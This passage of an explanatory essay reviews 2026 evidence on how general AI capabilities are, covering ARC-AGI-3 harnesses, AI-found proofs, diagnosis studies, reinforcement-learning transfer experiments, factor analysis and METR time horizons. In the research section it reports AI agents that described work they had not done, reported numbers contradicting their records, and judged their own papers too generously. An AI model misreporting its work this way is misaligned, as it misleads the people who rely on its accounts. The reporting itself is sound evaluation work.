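Part of that last jump came from a change in the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses, the software that connects a model to the game. With the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes between moves. With the "provider adapter", it also keeps its hidden reasoning, and the software condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* had already described the effect of such changes on GPT-5.6.

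| Model | Best listed score | Standard harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 49.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 70.3% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. Using the adapter with reasoning set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7%, 34 points above its best standard result.

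The title of TNW's article is exaggerated. The adapter contains no information about the games and mostly stops the model from losing its earlier work. People remember what they were thinking a move ago, so testing with the adapter is arguably the fairer way to compare models with people, while the standard harness is better for comparing models with each other. By either measure, the models had improved enormously since March.

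Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than machines. The full run with the adapter cost about $19,000. The standard run cost about $26,000 at the maximum reasoning setting but almost $50,000 with the setting at "none". Human testers received $115 for a 90-minute session plus $5 per completed game, so each game they tried cost about $13 before bonuses.

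Smaller systems score nearly as well. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports public leaderboard scores of 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3 with an openly available language model. The ARC-AGI-3 entry ran for nine hours on a single graphics processor, without training on the test games. But Frieder built a separate procedure for each contest and credits the scores to many complementary choices, so the scores reflect his engineering as well as the model.

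The game results are strong evidence that the same trained model can learn unfamiliar rules quickly, which Gato and XLand's agent could do only to a limited extent. However, outsiders can't rule out that developers trained their models on large numbers of similar games. The games are deterministic and have fixed goals, and ARC Prize has stressed that perfect scores would not prove AGI. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the result impressive but wrote that nobody yet knows how robust the ability is, and that he expects "loads of problems" in open-ended real-world tasks. ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

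### Problems without a stored answer

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a general-purpose language model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. The organizers keep the problems secret until the day of the contest, so the models were unlikely to have memorized the solutions. The models wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limit. A year earlier, AlphaProof had needed people to translate the problems into formal language and had taken up to three days to solve some of them.

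Google's version of Gemini was not entirely general-purpose, because Google had given it extra training in mathematical reasoning, a collection of worked solutions and some general tips on Olympiad problems. All six problems had known solutions that a gifted teenager might find in a few hours.

In 2026, AI models settled questions that professional mathematicians had failed to answer for decades.

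Paul Erdős posed the unit distance problem in 1946, asking how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than n. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof (The Decoder, 2026, *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*).

According to the Jacobian conjecture, if polynomial formulas that turn one point into another stretch or shrink space by the same nonzero factor everywhere, other polynomial formulas can undo them. For example, (x, y) → (x, y − x²) undoes (x, y) → (x, y + x²). By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that anyone can verify the counterexample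 extremely quickly, but that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it.

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. Alpöge had guided the approach, and said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

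People posed all three questions, and the earlier mathematics in the models' training data must have helped. This doesn't make the results less new, since mathematicians also build on earlier work. The models could not have memorized the answers, because no answers existed in their training data.

Famous proofs are still a selected sample, since companies rarely announce the conjectures their models made no progress on. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) avoids this bias by fixing the list of problems in advance. It gave nine AI systems the same 113 problems, many of them unsolved, and had a computer check the answers. Only three of the nine produced new solutions, and all three were versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.6. Later models are stronger. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier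 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems with known answers.

A model also doesn't need to be as reliable when its answers can be checked. If it finds a valid proof in only 1% of its attempts, 500 independent attempts have a more than 99% chance of producing at least one, and Lean can reject the invalid ones. A patient can't filter out wrong diagnoses this way.

### Diagnosis, software and reliability

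The new proofs are excellent evidence of novelty but not of breadth, because they all come from one field. To show breadth, the same model must do well in many fields, though the tasks needn't be new. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) provides some evidence of this. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on tests of scientific research tasks, building interactive 3D scenes and planning for robots, and second to Claude Fable 5.2 on the hardest physics problems and on factual knowledge. No expert system or game-playing agent covered anything like this range.

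Reliability depends on how often a model succeeds on ordinary cases and how bad its failures are. If each step of a job succeeds 95% of the time and nobody corrects the errors, a ten-step job succeeds only about 60% of the time.

Microsoft's study of medical diagnosis, published in *Science* in October 2026, measured success rates directly. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI (2026), in *Building Medical Superintelligence*, gives the results:

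| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36%, with reference materials |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The second row matters more for everyday medicine. It also makes it less likely that the system succeeded only because its training data covered famous cases.

An earlier version of the study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori and colleagues, 2025), explains how such a simulation works. A language model plays a panel of five doctors, whose jobs include listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests and arguing against the leading diagnosis. A second model has the case file and answers the panel's questions. If the panel orders a test that the file doesn't mention, the second model makes up a plausible result.

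MAI-DxO is a general language model plus a procedure designed for diagnosis. This approach still needs far less work per disease than IBM's Watson for Oncology did. But the simulation leaves out much of a doctor's job. It does not involve examining a frightened patient or noticing an evasive answer, and every case has a known diagnosis. The physicians were generalists, who could have consulted a specialist outside the experiment. The study shows that the system is better than the physicians at choosing questions and interpreting the answers, but a trial with real patients would be needed to show whether it improves their health.

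Software is a stricter test of reliability, because a program can pass its tests and still be badly written. FrontierCode 2.0, which Cognition launched in October 2026, grades changes to a program on whether its maintainers would accept them. In Anthropic's comparison the next month, Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score, 49.1%. If maintainers would accept roughly that share of its changes, the model could save a developer a lot of time, but the developer would still need to read each change before accepting it, because about half would be bad.

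## Whether gains in one field carry over to others

The strongest language models are good at mathematics, programming and medical diagnosis. Skills that a model learns in one field may spread to the others, or developers may have trained the models in each field separately. In the second case, success in these fields is little evidence of how the models would do in a field they weren't trained on. Researchers can investigate this by training a model in one field and testing it in another. They can also check whether models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, but that evidence is weaker.

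### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt. Most uses of a language model don't come with one, but a computer can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or run a program against a set of tests. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses such checks as the reward. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, describe a common version, which works roughly like this:

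1. The model writes several answers to the same problem.
2. A checker gives each answer a reward r of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Each answer gets an "advantage", A = (r − mean) / standard deviation, where the mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards in the group.
4. Training makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely and those in the others less likely. It limits the size of each update and often adds a penalty for drifting far from the original model.

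Suppose the model gets two out of eight answers right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight are right or all are wrong, no answer is better than the others and the model learns nothing from the problem.

The checker tests only the final answer, so the model can develop its own way of reaching it. Developers hope that some of the habits the model picks up, such as verifying its work or giving up on a bad approach, will also help in fields that have no checker.

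### Changing the problems and the reward separately

Developers usually train models for conversation with a reward model, a second network trained on people's preferences to score whole answers. So a model trained on mathematics and one trained on conversation normally differ in both their training problems and the kind of reward they received. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, separated these two factors. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from Alibaba, with the same algorithm and 5,000 prompts each. The prompts were competition mathematics, questions from many academic subjects, or ordinary chat requests.

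The table shows five of the eight conditions. HumanEval consists of short programming problems. The last two columns show how often another language model preferred each condition's answers over those of a version of GPT-4.

| Prompts and reward | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Open-ended requests (AlpacaEval 2) | Open-ended requests (Arena-Hard) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
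| No further training | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Many subjects, checker | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Many subjects, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics raised the programming score by 24 points, although the prompts contained almost no programming. Chat training raised the mathematics score almost as much as mathematics training did, although only 4.4% of the chat prompts were about mathematics or statistics. HumanEval reached at least 78.0 in all eight conditions, which included three mixtures of chat with other prompts. (It reached 77.4 in an extra run with a smaller reward model.)

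The quality of open-ended answers depended much more on the training. It was highest when models trained on chat prompts with a reward model, and far lower when they trained with a checker. Training on more checkable questions did not make up the difference. General-Reasoner, a model of the same size trained on 46 times as many prompts, scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval 2.

Some of the programming gain probably came from learning how to present answers rather than from transfer between fields. Qwen3-4B-Base had not yet learned to answer requests the way a chatbot does. When Yin and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B-Base, that model started at only 32.9 on HumanEval and rose to between 84.8 and 90.2. A model twice the size is unlikely to be a much worse programmer than the 4B model, so its low starting score probably reflects how it presented its answers. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct,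 which could already follow instructions, started at 54.9 and ended between 54.3 and 56.7. Training on mathematics may therefore have mostly taught the Qwen models to use programming skill they already had from pretraining.

Yin and colleagues argue that the mathematics gains, at least, reflect better reasoning. Reasoning errors fell from 26.6% of the MATH500 problems to about 20%, while badly formatted correct answers were rare throughout. But they counted answers that kept repeating themselves as reasoning errors, so the decline may partly reflect fewer repetitive answers.

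The same doubt applies to the rise in Arena-Hard from 26.5 to 64.2 after training only on checkable mathematics. About a quarter of the model's answers hit the length limit before training, but only 3% did afterward. Comparing the trained models is more informative because they had all learned to finish an answer. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge, the lead of chat training over the two checker conditions on Arena-Hard shrank from about 14 points to about 8, but the order stayed the same.

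### Does mathematics training spread?

Huan, Li and colleagues tested more than 20 existing, openly available reasoning models in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025). Most of the models that did well in mathematics had not improved in other areas. Gains carried over better in models trained by reinforcement learning than in those trained by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce written solutions.

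Since the 20 models differed in many ways, Huan and colleagues then trained Qwen3-14B-Base with each method on the same mathematics problems. The solutions for supervised fine-tuning came from a larger model.

| Test | Before | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
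| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Questions about a passage (CoQA) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

The measure of transfer was a model's average percentage gain on other tests divided by its average percentage gain in mathematics. By this measure, 79.6% of the reinforcement learning model's gain carried over to four other tests of reasoning. The figure is misleading because a low starting score inflates the percentage gain. Planning rose from 10.7 to 65.4, a gain of 511%, which accounts for almost nine tenths of the total gain on the four tests. The original model's score of 10.0 on CoQA is also suspiciously low, since GPT-3 scored above 80 in 2020, though probably on a more lenient measure. As in the HumanEval results, some of the improvement may only reflect better-presented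 answers.

The result still seemed to show that reinforcement learning spreads skills and imitation doesn't. Several papers in 2026 disputed this.

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, got a result similar to that of Huan and colleagues when they trained a model on written solutions for a single pass, but they then trained for longer. In one comparison, the score for following instructions fell from 64.2% before training to 59.8% after one pass through 20,000 solutions, then rose to 68.9% after eight. Programming and science also improved, so some of the apparent damage came from stopping too early.

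Training the model on solutions to Countdown, a simple arithmetic game, raised its science score from 44.1% to 53.0% and its programming score from 37.5% to 43.8%. Training it on real mathematics solutions with the working removed raised those scores less. The game contains no science, so the model must have learned something from the working itself, such as how to check a step or go back and try again. Weaker models gained little or got worse, and often just wrote longer answers. Training on long solutions also made models more likely to comply with harmful requests.

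Hou and colleagues objected that earlier comparisons had given reinforcement learning more data. In their setup, reinforcement learning used eight attempts at each problem, while supervised fine-tuning used one correct solution. When they gave both methods the same number of attempts, including wrong ones, supervised fine-tuning did about as well as reinforcement learning on tests outside mathematics. Fine-tuning on the best mixture of solutions did better than reinforcement learning, but 90% of that mixture came from a model already trained by reinforcement learning. The experiment therefore shows that a model can pick up these benefits by imitation, but not that developers could have produced them without reinforcement learning.

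Reinforcement learning in one field doesn't always help in others. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model improved while the other got worse.

They suggest that training mainly changes which strategies a model chooses. On 240 questions, Qwen used an average of 3.24 different strategies per question before training and 2.66 after. In their simplified mathematical model, training keeps only the strategy that gets the most support from similar training problems. If several strategies tie, all of them survive in the same proportions to one another. In an invented example, a model calculates directly 50% of the time, tries small cases 30% and looks for a counterexample 20%. If the first two tie for the most support,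 training removes the third, and their shares rise to 62.5% and 37.5%. The model gets better at problems that suit the remaining strategies but can no longer solve a problem that needs a counterexample.

This explains how the same training can help one task and hurt another, but it doesn't fully fit real models. About 13% of Qwen's answers after training used a strategy that had not appeared in its 16 earlier answers to the same question. Qwen and Gemma may also have differed simply because the Gemma model had already learned to follow instructions, so it had less to gain from learning how to present an answer.

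Gains in mathematics can carry over to other fields, but how much depends on the model, the data and the length of training. A developer whose model improves at mathematics still has to test it in the other fields.

### Factor analysis of test scores

Training experiments are expensive, so researchers also look for patterns in the scores of existing models. If models that are good at mathematics are usually good at programming and conversation too, one underlying ability might explain all three. Factor analysis looks for such an ability. With a single factor, it treats each score as

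score = μ + λf + e

where μ is the average score on the test, f is the model's level on the hidden factor, λ is how strongly the test depends on that factor, and e is whatever is left over. Here are some invented scores:

| Model | Mathematics | Programming | Conversation | Factor f |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 40 | 40 | 55 | −1 |
| B | 60 | 55 | 60 | 0 |
| C | 80 | 70 | 65 | 1 |

A researcher sees only the scores and must infer the last column. One factor is enough to explain these scores. The averages are 60 for mathematics, 55 for programming and 60 for conversation, and the corresponding values of λ are 20, 15 and 5. Model C's programming score, for example, is 55 + 15 × 1 = 70. If a fourth model scored 80, 70 and 45, the researcher would need a second factor to explain its conversation score.

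Ryan Burnell and colleagues (2023), Yangjun Ruan and colleagues (2024) and, more recently, the research group Epoch AI found that one or a few common factors account for much of the variation in language models' scores.

A common factor is useful for predicting a missing score, but it doesn't show that one ability causes all the others. Suppose models A, B and C came out in 2022, 2024 and 2026, and their developer trained each new one with more computation and more data on all three subjects. Each score could then rise for its own reasons, even if nothing learned in mathematics helped with conversation. The table would look the same, and the common factor would reflect little more than the release date.

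The experiment by Yin and colleagues shows how much a correlation depends on which models are included. Across their eight trained models, the correlation between MATH500 and Arena-Hard is only 0.21. Adding the untrained model, which did badly on both, raises it to 0.89. The low figure doesn't prove that the two abilities are unrelated, because there are only eight models and their mathematics scores are all within four points of each other. Collections of benchmark results usually include both old, weak models and new, strong ones, so we would expect high correlations even if skills did not carry over between fields. Comparing models of similar age and training cost would be a better test.

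Dhar and colleagues define generality as expected performance across tasks, and argue that this definition doesn't require a hidden trait. They also found that a model with a higher score on the ARC grid puzzles did not necessarily do better on LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. A single factor would therefore miss some of what users care about.

### Task lengths across domains

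Percentages on different tests are hard to compare, because 60% may be excellent on one and poor on another. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, uses time instead. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Success rates fall gradually as tasks get longer. With METR's typical slope, doubling the length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8, so a model with a 100-minute horizon succeeds at about 35% of 200-minute tasks.

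METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied this idea to nine existing benchmarks and to data on Tesla's self-driving software.

| Domain | Time horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software, mathematics contests and science questions | 50 to more than 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
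| Tesla's self-driving software | Not directly comparable | About 20 months |

Models were therefore very uneven across fields. But a horizon 50 times shorter is only about 5.6 doublings behind. If horizons in both fields keep doubling every four months, the weaker field would reach the stronger field's current level in about two years.

A gap may also have a narrow cause. On one computer-use benchmark, 75% of the failures examined involved inaccurate mouse clicks. A model that reasoned well but clicked in the wrong place would do badly, and better clicking might raise its score a lot without any change in its reasoning.

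METR found no domain where progress was clearly slower than exponential. This is decent evidence that progress was not confined to mathematics and code, but as with factor analysis, developers may have worked on each field separately. The selection of fields is also narrow. Management and nursing, two of the most common well-paid jobs in the United States, depend on skills that the benchmarks mostly leave out. METR also notes that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes it easy to improve on them through reinforcement learning.

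The absolute horizons are now badly out of date, but the unevenness has lasted. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR still calls AI capabilities "jagged" and expects horizons across economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. METR also warns that even in software, an eight-hour horizon corresponds to what a new hire could do in a day, and that an experienced employee who knows the project could do more.

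### The "growing chasm"

If developers improve models mainly on tasks where a computer can check the answers, performance on other tasks may fall behind. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan discuss forecasts that AI will soon automate AI research. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks, and argue that most of the evidence for these forecasts comes from tasks where success is easy to verify.

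Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese article from Nature Portfolio, describes how Kapoor and his colleagues tested this with what they call a shadow evaluation. They took two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave only the research questions to a system built on Claude Opus 4.8. One was how to control a chatbot's personality precisely, and the other was how to design a fault detector for a type of neural network. The system had six days and $3,000 of computation for each. The original authors then graded its papers, since they knew the problems better than any other reviewer.

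The papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6. The system was good at the engineering. It ran hundreds of experiments without getting stuck, wrote a plausible literature review and caught its own fabrications. But it settled on a hypothesis too early, didn't backtrack when a method failed and reviewed its own work too generously. It also left much of its time and computation unused.

A larger test gave a similar result. In *Into the Unknown*, Welleck (2026) asked scientists at US national laboratories for unpublished follow-ups to their own papers, along with the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. Nine AI agents each wrote 15 papers on subjects such as plasma physics and quantum computing. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had not done or reported numbers that contradicted its records.

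In 2026, AI systems were clearly better at solving well-defined problems than at carrying out research projects. There is less evidence that this gap is growing. Showing that would require giving the same open-ended tasks to older and newer models and finding slower progress than on checkable tasks. The shadow evaluation tested one system on two questions at one point in time, so it can't show a trend.

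Ease of checking may not be the main reason that AI does better in some fields than others. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes agents trying to invent a training technique as good as one that people had recently developed. A computer could measure the result, but the agents' best attempts achieved only 15% of the improvement. OpenAI reported that agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs its models (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*), even though code is usually easier to check than research. These results suggest that originality and complexity can make a task hard even when a computer can score the answer.

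The best argument against a growing gap between fields is that developers can train models on open-ended tasks too. Yin and colleagues greatly improved the quality of open-ended answers with a reward model and 5,000 chat prompts, without hurting performance in mathematics, and quality was still rising as they added prompts. Welleck's lists of conditions could in principle provide a similar reward for research papers. Computer use was far behind software in METR's comparison but was improving about as fast. Some researchers told Nature that tighter controls on the agent would have fixed part of what went wrong in the shadow evaluation.

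This case is strongest for conversation, where a reader can judge an answer in a minute. It is weaker for research, because a reward model can only reward good work if it can recognize it. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), which tries to learn a reward from expert writing, notes that models trained without a reliable check tend to write fluent but low-quality text. Many of the papers in Welleck's test fit that description, and an unreliable reward model might have given them high scores.

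Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluations regularly with better models and software. If the scores from expert reviewers rise quickly, the gap will look like the lag in computer use. If the scores stay low while models keep improving at mathematics and code, that will be much better evidence of a widening gap than anyone has now.
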